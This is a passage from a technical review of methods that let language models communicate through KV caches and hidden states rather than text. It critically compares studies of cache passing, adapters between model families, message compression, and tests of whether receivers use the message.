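2. It takes up to 80 latent steps, and each step adds a position to the cache.
3. The critic places this cache before its own at every layer, reads its own instructions and takes latent steps of its own. The refiner then does the same with the critic's cache.
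4. The solver receives the refiner's cache and writes the answer.

Zou and colleagues tested this on nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine and programming, with Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. The agents in each system were copies of one model. They report that LatentMAS improves accuracy by up to 14.6% over a single model. The average gain over agents that exchange text is smaller, at 2.8% when the agents work in sequence and 4.6% when several specialists report to a summariser.

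These gains are evidently relative. Across the main tables' 24 comparisons for Qwen3 agents arranged in sequence, LatentMAS beats text by only about 1.5 points on average. Its 3.4-point gain on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, amounts to one more problem solved. The difference in speed is much larger, with LatentMAS running about four times as fast as text on average. But LatentMAS changes how the agents reason as well as what they send, so neither gain can be credited to the cache alone.

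Some current models keep part of their state outside the KV cache. Qwen3.5 combines ordinary attention with layers that keep a running summary instead of keys and values for each token. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Smieszek and Ge, 2026) extended LatentMAS to send these summaries along with the cache. With copies of Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy ranged from 4 points below that of agents that exchanged text to 10 points above it, on 100 questions per test. The summaries don't grow with the length of the text, so they make the message smaller for long inputs.

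### Sequences of hidden states

A sender can also write its message as usual and transmit the hidden states for the message's tokens. Interlat, by Du and others, does this with trained modules that prepare the states for the receiver. *StateBridge*, by Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), does it without training. It takes the last layer's states for the final 64 tokens of the message and finds a rotation that brings them close to those tokens' embeddings. It then scales each rotated vector to the usual length of an embedding, moves it 30% of the way towards the nearest token embedding, and places the results before the receiver's prompt.

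Peng and colleagues used the same sequence of four agents as LatentMAS, again with copies of one model in each system. They tested three Qwen3 models and OLMo3-7B-Think on up to eight benchmarks. StateBridge scored best or tied for best in 22 of 26 cases. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the scores for a single model, text agents and LatentMAS match those of Zou and colleagues to the decimal, so they are probably the published figures rather than new runs. This makes small differences hard to interpret.

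On OLMo3, LatentMAS averaged 55.1%, compared with 73.9% for text agents and 71.8% for a single model. The agents here are copies of one model, so their layers match exactly, and the result can't be explained by the differences in layer structure that Peng and colleagues suggest make cache passing fail. OLMo3 may perform poorly when its hidden states are fed back as inputs, which would be a problem with the reasoning steps and not with the cache.

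StateBridge's formulas suggest that the receiver may get little more than the last 64 tokens of the text. Before fitting the rotation, StateBridge centres and whitens both sets of vectors, rescaling each set to vary equally in all the directions it spans. With only 64 vectors in the 2,560 dimensions of Qwen3-4B's states, whitening normally leaves every vector equally far from every other, whatever the vectors were. The hidden states and the embeddings then form the same shape, so a rotation can map each token's hidden state exactly onto its embedding. When StateBridge restores the embeddings' original proportions, the result is almost exactly the original embeddings.

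One of the paper's tests is hard to reconcile with this. Ridge regression with a small penalty should also reproduce the embeddings, yet it lowered the average score by 7.5 points. The program may therefore differ from the formulas, for instance by fitting one rotation to many messages at once. Comparing the results with those from the plain embeddings of the same 64 tokens would settle the question.

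Peng and colleagues present a medical example as evidence that the states carry more than the words. The critic received states for the last 16 tokens of a plan and restated the plan, mentioning koilonychia (misshapen nails), a word that doesn't appear in those tokens. But the tokens include the name Plummer-Vinson syndrome, and koilonychia is one of its textbook signs, so the critic could have supplied the word from its own medical knowledge.

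The table shows how the models were related in each test and how accuracy compared with text.

| Test | Sender and receiver | Receiver sees the sender's question? | Accuracy compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and Li, two games | Copies | No | 6 to 16 points higher |
| Ramesh and Li, seven reasoning tests | Relatives | Yes | 11 points lower to 11 higher |
| Ramesh and Li, two tests across families | Separately trained | Yes | 0 to 24 points higher |
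| Zou and colleagues, Qwen3 agents in a row | Copies | Yes | About 1.5 points higher on average |
| Peng and colleagues | Copies | Yes | 3 to 4 points higher on average |

The only pairs of separately trained models also have the weakest text baseline. There is good evidence that an internal state can convey a message between copies of a model, but none of these results shows that it can do so between models from different companies without an adapter.

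### How much of a cache the receiver needs

A receiver that can read the sender's question needs only what the sender adds to it, but one that can't has to get everything from the message. In their 2026 study of cache sharing between agents, Chen and colleagues compared the two cases with Qwen3-4B as both sender and receiver. Because both were copies of the same model, the researchers could vary how much of the cache the sender transmitted without having to translate it.

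They divided the cache into 288 groups, each holding the keys and values that one set of attention heads uses in one layer, for all tokens. To rank the groups, they switched off random sets of heads in the sender 200 times and estimated how much each head contributed to accuracy. They then kept the highest-ranked groups and set the rest to zero. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

| Groups kept | Sees the question, best groups | Sees the question, random groups | Doesn't see it, best groups |
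|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.3 | 88.4 | Low |
| 50 | 87.6 | 60.5 | Low |
| 250 | – | – | 83.4 |
| 288 (all) | 91.7 | 91.7 | 88.0 |

When the receiver could see the question, it kept nearly all its accuracy with 10 selected groups. Ten random groups worked just as well, so the receiver was evidently relying on the question rather than on anything particular to the selected groups. The sender in this setup only reads the question and adds no reasoning, so a copy of it could compute everything in its cache from the question.

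Fifty random groups gave a much lower score than ten, so part of a cache can be worse than almost none. A group set to zero still affects attention. A key of zeros gets an attention score of 0 from every query, and attention exponentiates these scores, so the token still receives some weight and contributes a value of zero. Heads that should have read the question may then give part of their weight to these empty tokens. Because zeroed groups stay in the cache, the study measures how sensitive the receiver is to missing groups, but not how many bytes a sender could save.

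Without the question, the receiver's accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups and recovered only when the receiver had most of the cache. Results followed the same pattern on algebra problems and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The number of groups needed is uncertain because Chen and colleagues estimated the importance of 1,152 heads from only 200 trials, and fewer groups might be enough with a better ranking. But the contrast between the two receivers is large, so a compression method can look harmless simply because the receiver already has the information.

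In their later experiments with different models, Chen and colleagues estimate that sending a dense cache takes 27 to 30 megabytes per question, compared with 3 to 4 kilobytes for a text message.

### Selecting what to send

Several 2026 methods are designed to make the messages smaller. Orthogonal BackFill, which Li, An and Du describe in *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay*, drops part of the cache and adds some of the information from the dropped states back into the states it keeps. SelectKV, by Liao and colleagues, drops whole positions. It keeps every position an agent inherited from earlier agents and 90% of the new ones, giving priority to new positions that seem relevant or differ from their neighbours.

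SelectKV's measure of relevance is questionable. It averages a position's keys over all layers and heads, shrinks the sender's final hidden state to the same number of coordinates by averaging blocks of neighbouring ones, and takes the cosine between the two. The order of a hidden state's coordinates and their match with a key's coordinates are both arbitrary, so a high cosine gives little reason to think that a position matters.

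With copies of Qwen3-4B, SelectKV reduced the payload by only 9.7% to 9.9%. Compared with sending the full cache, accuracy stayed the same on two tests and fell by one point on three, but it fell from 89% to 83% on HumanEval+, a programming test. Each test had 100 questions, so even that drop could be chance, though a real loss is plausible because one missing detail can make a program fail. The agents could also read the question, so the scores may be a poor measure of how much information the dropped positions held.

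Selection matters more when the senders read long documents. Suppose three agents each read 40,000 tokens and pass their full caches to a fourth. The receiver must hold 120,000 positions as well as its own prompt, which defeats the purpose of dividing the reading. When Rossi and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, the receiver in every task had too little room left to write its answer.

The CacheBack method gives each sender the receiver's question after the sender has read its documents. The sender scores each earlier position by how much attention it receives from the words of the question, and keeps the positions with the highest scores. The passage that answers the question may receive strong attention from just one word, such as a name, while a plain average over the question would favour positions that receive a little attention from every word. CacheBack therefore raises the scores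 of positions whose attention is concentrated in a single word or a few words.

In a trial on 13 tasks, CacheBack kept 93% of the relevant evidence after an eightfold reduction, while the best method that ignored the question kept 68%. At a 128-fold reduction, CacheBack kept only 25%. The main test used 50 questions that each required facts from several Wikipedia articles. The receiver, again a copy of the sender, knew the question but had not read the articles, so the message had to supply the facts.

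| Model | Reduction in positions | Accuracy with text | Accuracy with CacheBack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4-fold | 40.7% | 55.3% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 32-fold | 38.7% | 59.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 4-fold | 52.0% | 59.3% |

These are the largest gains over text between copies in any study with a full set of real tasks. However, Rossi and colleagues report the best reduction for each model on the same 50 questions, which favours CacheBack. The text agents also wrote their reports with the question in mind, so the gains don't come from knowing what to look for.

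They may not come from the internal states either. CacheBack sends one vector per selected position in place of the keys and values, which reduces the size to about an eighteenth, and the receiver processes these vectors as input. For positions that come from the documents, Rossi and colleagues note that the sender could send the token's number in the vocabulary instead, which would make the message another 75 times smaller. That message would consist mostly of excerpts from the documents, plus a few latent steps. CacheBack uses the sender's internal states to decide which passages matter, but most of what the receiver needs from the sender could be sent as text.

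## Building a channel between different models

Copies of a model can use each other's KV caches as they are, but two different models need an adapter. Four designs illustrate the main options. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses the sender's cache to correct the receiver's. Dery and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, translate each model's cache into and out of a space that all the models share. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (Heo, Shafipour and colleagues, 2026) calculates a linear map by ridge regression. Chen and colleagues, who also ran the cache-retention study with copies of Qwen3-4B, use dense alignment, their term for training an adapter to rebuild the receiver's whole cache.

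### Five mismatches to bridge

A cache has one position per token, so two tokenizers can produce caches of different lengths for the same text. Suppose the sender's tokenizer splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", and the receiver's splits it into "unbeliev" and "able". Fu and colleagues split each of the receiver's tokens again with the sender's tokenizer and use the longest piece, so "unbeliev" gets the sender's state for "believ". Chen and colleagues pair tokens that end at the same character, which gives the same result here. This rule suits transformers well because the text up to the end of both tokens is the same. Chen and colleagues need these pairs only to train the adapter. The other two groups used only models that share a tokenizer.

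The models may also differ in depth. For example, Qwen3-4B has 36 layers and Qwen3-0.6B has 28. Fu and colleagues match layers starting from the last, so they pair layer 1 of the smaller model with layer 9 of the larger and leave the larger model's first eight layers unused. Chen and colleagues match layers at the same relative depth. Heo and colleagues measure which of the sender's layers best predict each of the receiver's layers, and use several of them together. Dery and colleagues merge all of a model's layers into one long vector per token and let the receiver's adapter separate them again.

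Attention heads that share keys and values form groups. The order of these groups within a layer is arbitrary, and their number can differ between models. The adapter of Chen and colleagues matches groups by position, so it fills the receiver's third group from the sender's third, whatever that group does. This is questionable because the information that the receiver's third group needs may be in the sender's fifth. If the receiver has more groups than the sender, the adapter reuses the sender's groups in turn, and if it has fewer, the adapter ignores some of them. Heo and colleagues avoid the problem of matching by position by calculating each of the receiver's groups from all the groups in the chosen layers.

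The rotation that marks a token's position affects only the keys in a cache. With a rotation of 30 degrees per position, the key (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) at position 3 and (−1, 0) at position 6. If the receiver uses different angles, an adapter that converts rotated keys would need a different conversion for every position. Heo et al. and Chen et al. therefore undo the sender's rotation, convert the key, and apply the receiver's rotation for the key's new position.

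Heo and colleagues tested omitting that last rotation when Qwen3-14B sends its cache to Qwen3-32B. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.0% to 4.2%, but on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, it fell only from 80.7% to 75.4%. An easy test can therefore fail to reveal a serious fault in a channel. Leaving the rotation in when both fitting and using the map worked about as well as removing it. The main reason to remove it is that the same map should then work for longer texts and for models with other rotation angles.

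The last mismatch is that each model has its own arbitrary coordinates, so the adapter has to learn to convert between them. As in stitching, training can reward either a close match with the receiver's own states or good output from the receiver.

| Design | Converter | Training target | Does the receiver also read the sender's text? | Different model families? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | A neural network for each layer | Correct responses | Yes | Yes |
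| Dery and colleagues | Two small transformers for each model | The continuation of a text | No | No |
| Heo and colleagues | A matrix for each group of heads | The receiver's own cache | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | A small neural network for each group of heads | The receiver's own cache, then worked solutions | Tested both ways | One pair |

### Correcting the receiver's cache

In Cache-to-Cache, both models read the same text. For each layer of the receiver, a network called a fuser takes both caches and calculates a correction, which the system adds to the receiver's cache. A gate turns the correction on or off at each layer. Fu and colleagues trained the fusers on 500,000 general question-and-answer examples and kept both language models frozen.

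Their main receiver was Qwen3-0.6B, which they tested on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The table averages the four scores, in percent.

| Source of the second cache | Cache-to-Cache | Text message |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 48.8 | 45.8 |
| Another copy of Qwen3-0.6B | 46.4 | – |
| None, receiver fine-tuned on the same data | 41.5 | – |
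| None | 37.0 | – |

In the fourth row, the sender is a copy of the receiver, so it has no information that the receiver lacks. It still produced a gain of 9.5 points, compared with 11 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Llama-3.2-1B, the only sender in the table from another company, gained just 0.2 points more than the copy. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the fusers, which had 478 million weights in the Qwen2.5 test, compared with the receiver's 596 million. Fu and colleagues conclude that the gains don't come purely from added capacity. The 1.5-point difference between Qwen2.5 and the copy supports that, but it is a small part of the total gain.

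The text messages were also weak. The prompt asked the sender for one sentence of background knowledge and told it not to answer the question, but its cache could still contain an answer.

The evidence that something useful passes between the models is better when the sender is much stronger. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions from many subjects, Qwen3-4B scored 71.4% and Qwen3-0.6B 35.5%. With the larger model's cache, the smaller one reached 45.9%, and with a more complex fuser it reached 62.8%. But these prompts end with "The correct answer is", so the sender's cache may already contain its choice of letter. The fuser could therefore raise the score by passing on that letter, as some trained stitches do.

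Cache-to-Cache also depends on the receiver reading the text itself. When Fu and colleagues replaced the receiver's cache with the converted one instead of combining the two, the average score fell to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Chen and colleagues later gave the question only to the sender, and no Cache-to-Cache pair solved more than 3% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems. That test is harsh, because the original method trains the fusers on text that both models read. Still, these results mean that Cache-to-Cache in its published form can improve a receiver's answers but can't convey information the receiver hasn't read.

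Its clearest advantage is speed. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender, an answer on MMLU-Redux took 0.45 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds when the models communicated by text. Combining the caches took 0.09 seconds, while writing the sender's message took 1.3 seconds.

### A space that every model can use

Dery and colleagues give each model two adapters, one that translates its cache into the shared space and one that translates from the shared space into its own coordinates. Each adapter is a transformer, usually about a quarter of the model's size. To train the adapters, the researchers run one model on the start of a text, translate its cache through the shared space, and have another model predict the rest from the translated cache, without access to the start itself.

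All the models were small, with 100 to 400 million weights, not counting token embeddings. The most relevant test used two models of 200 million weights that differed only in their random starting weights. The table gives the average next-token loss, where lower is better.

| Conversion | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own cache | 3.089 | 3.117 |
| None (raw cache from the other model) | 4.941 | 3.967 |
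| Linear map | 3.090 | 3.110 |
| Small transformers, 238 million weights | 3.076 | 3.110 |
| Small transformers, 645 million weights | 3.056 | 3.076 |

When the first model used the other model's cache without conversion, it gave the correct next token, on geometric average, only about 16% of the probability it gave with its own cache. A linear map removed nearly all of that loss, although the map had at least 269 million weights. For these models, which had the same design and training data, most of the loss evidently came from their different coordinates, which a linear map can correct.

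The larger adapters did better than the model's own cache, but this doesn't show that the sender contributed new knowledge. In earlier experiments, mapping a model's own cache into the shared space and back also improved it. The adapters perform extra computation, and the largest set had more weights than both models together.

These losses also average over a long continuation. Later words depend less on the missing start, so a poor translation might raise the loss only slightly. A stricter test uses soft prompts, which are sets of trained vectors that replace written instructions. Dery and colleagues trained soft prompts on one model to reproduce the effect of hidden instructions, then translated them for another. On 200 new instructions, the translated prompts worked much better than random ones and nearly as well as prompts trained on the second model. The second model had no other source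 for the instruction, so the adapters must have carried much of it across.

Dery and colleagues' method conflicts with that of Chen and colleagues on whether to train the adapter to match the receiver's own cache. Dery and colleagues got a loss of about 3.41 when they trained only on the continuation, and 3.53 to 3.63 when they also gave full weight to matching the cache. Direct matching was sometimes too strict in stitching, too. It may still be useful when the training tasks are narrow, because it makes the adapter preserve information that those tasks don't need.

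### A linear map without gradual training

Heo and colleagues converted caches for a narrower purpose, to avoid reprocessing a whole conversation when a company switches between models of different sizes partway through. For a text of 32,768 tokens, converting the cache from Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-32B took 0.28 seconds, while reading the text again took 7 seconds. The receiver could have produced the cache itself, so the method only saves computation.

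Fitting the map takes only 500 passages of 1,024 tokens each. For each group of heads in the receiver, the researchers use ridge regression to predict the keys from the sender's keys in the chosen layers, and the values from the sender's values in those layers. One layer of Qwen3-14B explained 56% of the variance in the larger model's keys and 32% in its values. Using several layers raised these figures to 79% and 65%.

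The tests covered six model pairs from three families on five benchmarks. The table gives the receiver's accuracy as a share of its normal accuracy. The second column corrects for guessing, so 0% is chance and 100% is the receiver's normal accuracy.

| Sender and receiver | Average kept | Corrected for guessing | Kept on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14B to 32B | 97.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3, 8B to 32B | 87.5% | 80.7% | 68.8% |
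| Ministral 3, 3B to 8B | 76.2% | 65.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 72.8% | 62.9% | 18.2% |
| Ministral 3, 3B to 14B | 44.2% | 14.7% | 3.2% |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | 41.6% | 11.1% | 1.6% |

Heo and colleagues report that the first four pairs keep 73% to 98% of the receiver's accuracy. Only the first pair is close to a working replacement. The 70-billion-parameter Llama lost more than four fifths of its accuracy on GSM8K, which requires multi-step reasoning, so the small model would probably do better answering alone.

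#### Why a small error can ruin the result

How well a map predicts the receiver's cache is only weakly linked to how well the map works. The maps from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B and from Ministral 3B to 8B each explained 84% of the variance in the keys, and both receivers kept over 90% of their accuracy on HellaSwag. In the reverse direction, the Ministral pair kept 93%, but the Llama pair kept only 37%.

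Attention doesn't use all parts of a key equally, so an adapter that explains more of the variance in the keys can still distort attention more. Suppose two tokens have the keys (1, 10) and (0, −10), and the query is (2, 0). The scores are 2 and 0, so the first token gets about 88% of the attention. One adapter returns (1, 7) and (0, −7), which explains 91% of the variance. The scores don't change, because the query's second coordinate is 0. Another adapter returns (0, 10) and (1, −10), which explains 99% of the variance. The scores become 0 and 2, so the second token now gets about 88% of the attention.

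Heo and colleagues therefore compared each attention head's output with the output it would have produced using the receiver's own cache. Across 12 tests, the similarity of these outputs correlated at 0.57 with the accuracy retained on HellaSwag, while the explained variance of the keys correlated at −0.20. Output similarity is the better predictor, but it accounts for only about a third of the variation in accuracy, and with 12 tests its correlation is near the limit of what chance could plausibly produce.

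A map can also fit the passages used to calculate it and fail on other text. On HellaSwag, the key error for the two worst Ministral pairs was several times what always returning the average key would have produced. When the researchers replaced each matrix with a small neural network, the share of accuracy kept rose from 68% to 92% for one pair and from 59% to 96% for the other. They attribute this to moving the errors away from the directions that attention uses. But the total error also fell sharply, so for these pairs we can't tell which change mattered more. The third Ministral pair supports their explanation better. Its key error was also slightly higher than the average key would have produced, yet it kept 93% of its accuracy, and a neural network that removed most of the error didn't improve accuracy.

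### Rebuilding the whole cache

Chen and colleagues' adapter has two small neural networks for each of the receiver's groups, one for keys and one for values. For Qwen3-4B, this comes to about 300 million weights. They train it in two phases:

1. Both models read the same general text, and the adapter learns to turn the sender's cache into the receiver's. This takes 30,000 steps.
2. The adapter learns to make the receiver write correct solutions to problems from GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and the algebra part of MATH. The receiver wrote these solutions itself beforehand, with the correct answers as a guide. It sees the question in half of the examples and gets only the converted cache in the other half. This takes 2,000 steps.

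The researchers connected Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B in all six sender-receiver pairings. The table shows accuracy in percent when Qwen3-8B sent its cache to Qwen3-4B. They trained the adapter on the kinds of problem in the first three tests but not those in the last three.

| Test | Receiver alone | Text, with question | Cache, with question | Text, without question | Cache, without question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
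| GSM8K | 82.4 | 89.4 | 91.8 | 28.0 | 91.4 |
| MATH-500 | 44.2 | 63.2 | 83.4 | 69.4 | 81.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 89.2 | 91.0 | 93.0 | 23.7 | 93.6 |
| MMLU-Redux | 65.0 | 79.4 | 77.9 | 25.2 | 77.1 |
| MedQA | 47.7 | 66.5 | 66.3 | 22.9 | 64.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.0 | 87.0 | 89.6 | 23.2 | 90.0 |

When the receiver could see the question, the cache did better than text on the three trained tests in all six directions. On the other tests, text did better in every comparison on MMLU-Redux and in five of six on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, while the cache did better in every comparison on OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science.

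When only the sender saw the question, the cache beat text in 33 of 36 comparisons. A receiver could not reach 91% on GSM8K by guessing, so the cache must have conveyed the question, or at least its solution. This is the strongest evidence from any of the four designs that one model can pass information to a different model through its internal state.

The comparison with text is less impressive, because the text messages evidently failed to convey the multiple-choice questions. A receiver that gets a useful message should score much higher than 24% on ARC-Challenge, and in another test by the same researchers, a message from an older, weaker model gave 75%. On MATH-500, where the text messages worked, the cache was better by only one point on average over the six directions. The cache scored below text in three comparisons, all on MATH-500.

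#### The saving in computation

Chen and colleagues compare 6.56 trillion operations (TFLOPs) per question for the cache with 33.91 for text, but the cache figure is for a receiver without the question and the text figure is for one with it. When the receiver has the question, the cache takes 7.95 TFLOPs and text takes 33.91. Without the question, the figures are 6.56 and 32.75, so text takes four to five times as much computation as the cache.

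For each model, the estimate multiplies twice the number of weights by the number of tokens the model reads or writes. Most of the computation for text comes from the sender writing 1,000 or more tokens, which the receiver then reads. The estimate leaves out the adapter, which, with 300 million weights, would add only about 0.1 TFLOPs. It also leaves out moving and storing the cache, which is thousands of times larger than the message.

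Part of the saving comes from training the combined system to write shorter solutions, not from communication. Qwen3-4B alone used 9.18 TFLOPs, more than the two models together used with the cache, because it wrote about 1,000 tokens per question. With the adapter, it wrote about 400. A receiver trained by itself on the same solutions might save as much.

#### Better than having the documents?

A test with three agents produced a more surprising result. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles. Two senders each read one of the articles, along with some irrelevant ones, before anyone asked the question. The receiver then got the question, other irrelevant articles and the two converted caches. Chen and colleagues compared this receiver with one that got all the articles as text and another that got the senders' articles as labelled text messages. The table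 shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

| Senders and receiver | Converted caches | All articles as text | Articles as labelled messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B to 4B | 56.0 | 35.9 | 23.8 |
| 4B to 8B | 57.8 | 53.5 | 47.5 |
| 14B to 4B | 39.1 | 35.9 | 23.8 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that how evidence is represented matters, not only whether it is available. The senders had only the articles, so their caches can't contain more evidence than the full text. The idea that the caches help because they contain a stronger model's understanding of that evidence doesn't fit the results, since the 4B senders also helped the 8B receiver, and the 14B senders helped the 4B receiver much less than the 8B senders did.

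Training on the task is the more likely explanation. The researchers trained these adapters for 5,000 steps on about 20,000 HotpotQA examples, whereas the receivers that read text had no such training. An adapter can learn to make the receiver answer in the expected form, which helps a lot when only an exact match counts. The scores are also sensitive to presentation. In the last two columns, both receivers had the same evidence, but the 4B model scored 12 points lower when part of it came as labelled messages. A proper test of the claim would require training the receiver on the same examples with the articles as text.

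### How separate are the Qwen3 models?

Most of these results come from pairs of Qwen3 models. These models share a training recipe, and the smaller ones were trained on the outputs of larger ones, but that alone shouldn't give them the same internal coordinates.

Two of them seem to share coordinates anyway. Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, transferred caches between Qwen3 models with no adapter at all. This is possible when the caches have the same shape, as they do for the 4B and 8B models and for the 0.6B and 1.7B models. He either replaced the receiver's cache with the sender's or mixed the two, a method he calls CacheFuse:

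mixed cache = θ · (sender's cache) + (1 − θ) · (receiver's cache).

The table gives accuracy on ARC-Challenge, where guessing gives about 25%.

| Sender and receiver | Receiver alone | Sender's cache only | Best mixture | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B to 4B | 87.0 | 83.5 | 91.7 | 90.2 |
| 4B to 8B | 91.2 | 39.2 | 91.7 | 92.0 |
| 1.7B to 0.6B | 52.7 | 24.4 | 61.1 | 59.4 |
| 0.6B to 1.7B | 73.9 | 23.7 | 74.7 | 70.3 |

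The smaller pair behaves as we would expect if the models' coordinates were unrelated. But Qwen3-4B answered 83.5% of the questions correctly from the raw cache of Qwen3-8B. If these two models had started from unrelated random weights, the order of their heads and the coordinates of their values would differ, and the score should have been close to chance. The most likely explanation is that their weights have a common origin, for example because the developers built one model partly from the other. This is an inference from one researcher's multiple-choice tests, and comparing the weights directly, as Sweeney did for other models, could confirm it.

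Khare stresses that a mixture can beat both models, but he chose the best θ on the test questions. With θ chosen on separate training questions, the 8B-to-4B mixture scored 91.2% on ARC-Challenge, the same as Qwen3-8B alone, and 84.4% on OpenBookQA, slightly below Qwen3-8B's 85.0%. It still clearly beat Qwen3-4B alone.

Another doubt about mixing is that the gain in the smaller pair may not come from the sender. The cache of Qwen3-1.7B was useless to Qwen3-0.6B by itself, but mixing 20% of it into the receiver's own cache raised accuracy by 8 points. Mixing also shrinks the receiver's keys and values by a fifth, which makes its attention less concentrated. Shrinking them by the same amount without adding the sender's cache would test whether this explains the gain.

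This possible relationship affects how we should interpret Chen and colleagues' results. One way to judge their adapters is to compare the receiver's accuracy with and without the question, as the table does for GSM8K. If the translation is good, hiding the question should make little difference.

| Sender and receiver | With question | Without question | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B to 4B | 91.8 | 91.4 | 0.5 |
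| Qwen3, 4B to 8B | 93.0 | 91.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3, 14B to 4B | 91.1 | 82.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3, 14B to 8B | 93.0 | 84.2 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3, 4B to 14B | 93.9 | 82.3 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3, 8B to 14B | 94.1 | 81.6 | 12.5 |
| Mistral-7B to Qwen3-4B | 90.4 | 65.0 | 25.4 |

Translation between the Qwen3 4B and 8B models, whose raw caches are partly compatible, loses almost nothing. The other Qwen3 pairs lose about ten points, and the only pair from different companies loses 25. The 4B and 8B models also have the same number of layers, which may help. Their nearly perfect result is a poor guide to how well translation can work between separately trained models.

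### From one company's model to another's

The last row of that table comes from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. This result is the best available test of the hard version of the question, because the two models have different developers and tokenizers and the receiver has no access to the sender's input.

| Test | Text, without question | Cache, without question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.2 | 65.0 |
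| MATH-500 | 34.6 | 54.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 75.4 | 77.1 |
| MMLU-Redux | 61.5 | 55.7 |
| MedQA | 51.8 | 41.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 74.6 | 73.0 |

The cache beat text on the three tests that its training covered and lost on the other three. Its accuracy there was still far above chance, so it conveyed much of each question. But text needed no training, so its accuracy didn't depend on which subjects the training covered. Vec2vec's translations also got much worse on unfamiliar text.

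When Qwen3-4B was also given the question, Mistral's cache beat text on all six tests. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B scored 79.6% with Mistral's cache, compared with 44.2% alone and 46.2% with Mistral's text. It scored 83.4% and 82.6% with caches from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Mistral is a much weaker sender, yet its cache gave nearly the same result, so most of the improvement probably comes from the adapter's training on worked solutions. Sending Qwen3-4B a cache for a different question would test this.

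Fu and colleagues tested more model families, but their receivers always had the question, and the copy of Qwen3-0.6B did almost as well as Llama. Heo and colleagues leave transfer between families to future work. The evidence for a direct channel between separately trained language models from different companies therefore comes mainly from one sender, one receiver and one adapter.

None of the five studies includes a frontier model. The largest receiver was Llama 3.1 70B, which kept less than a fifth of its accuracy on GSM8K. Outsiders generally can't test closed models this way, because they would need to read and write the model's cache. A developer could connect its own models, but those may be related to each other. Fu and colleagues found that larger receivers gained less, partly because they already had more of the sender's knowledge.

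### Connecting ten models

An adapter like those Chen and colleagues or Heo and colleagues use works in one direction, from one sender to one receiver. Ten models that all need to exchange caches therefore need 10 × 9 = 90 adapters. With a shared space, each model needs one adapter into the space and one out of it, for a total of 20.

The maps of Heo and colleagues take up 4 to 12 gigabytes each, so 90 of them would fill roughly 360 to 1,080 gigabytes. Fitting one map takes 47 to 87 minutes on a machine with eight H100 graphics cards, so fitting all 90 would take three to five and a half days, which a large company could afford. Storing the maps and testing each one would probably be the greater burden, since even pairs of models from the same family can fail for no obvious reason.

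A new version of one model could make its old adapters unreliable. The developer would then have to replace 18 of the 90 adapters in a pairwise system, nine for sending and nine for receiving, but only two in a system with a shared space. Light fine-tuning mostly preserves a model's coordinates, so the old adapters might continue to work, but the developer would have to check them. A version trained from new random weights would need new adapters.

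Dery and colleagues showed that a new model can be added to an existing shared space. They first trained a space for three models with different starting weights. They then added a fourth, training its two adapters with only two of the existing models and keeping the other adapters fixed. The fourth model could still exchange caches with the remaining model, with a slightly higher loss than on the trained routes.

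However, all four models had the same size, design, vocabulary and training data. With ten models from different companies, the shared space would have to hold whatever any of them can represent, and the first models connected to it would determine its form. If a later model had distinctions that the space couldn't express, its adapters would lose them, and fixing that could mean retraining all 20 adapters.

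Another option is to use one existing model's coordinates as the shared space. The other nine models would then need 18 adapters in total, but most messages would be translated twice, and each translation would introduce errors. With text, a new model can join without any adapter.

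## Checking that the receiver uses the message

Suppose a receiver answers 60% of questions correctly alone and 70% with another model's converted cache. The extra ten points might come from what the sender worked out about each question, or from the computation the channel adds. The mere presence of a message can also change how the receiver answers, for example by making it finish in the expected format. A trained adapter alone can improve the receiver too. Cache-to-Cache showed this by using a copy of the receiver as the sender, which worked almost as well as using a different model.

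A direct test is to change only the message. If the receiver does equally well with a message about a different question, the content of the message didn't produce the gain.

### Signalling and listening

Researchers studying agents that learn their own signals have already faced this problem. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where the messages change another agent's behaviour.

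In one experiment, pairs of small networks were trained to play simple games. In each round, both networks saw a new table of payoffs, sent each other a symbol and then chose an action. The symbols came to predict the sender's own next action, as if the networks were announcing their plans. Yet changing the symbol had practically no effect on the other network's choice in 89% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight.

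The researchers then trained new pairs in which each agent received a random symbol instead of the one its partner sent. The sent symbols could no longer influence the partner, but they predicted the sender's next action just as well. The two-action games scored 0.20 on the researchers' measure in both conditions. Symbols and actions were linked because one network produced both from the same internal state. When separate networks produced them, the score fell to 0.03.

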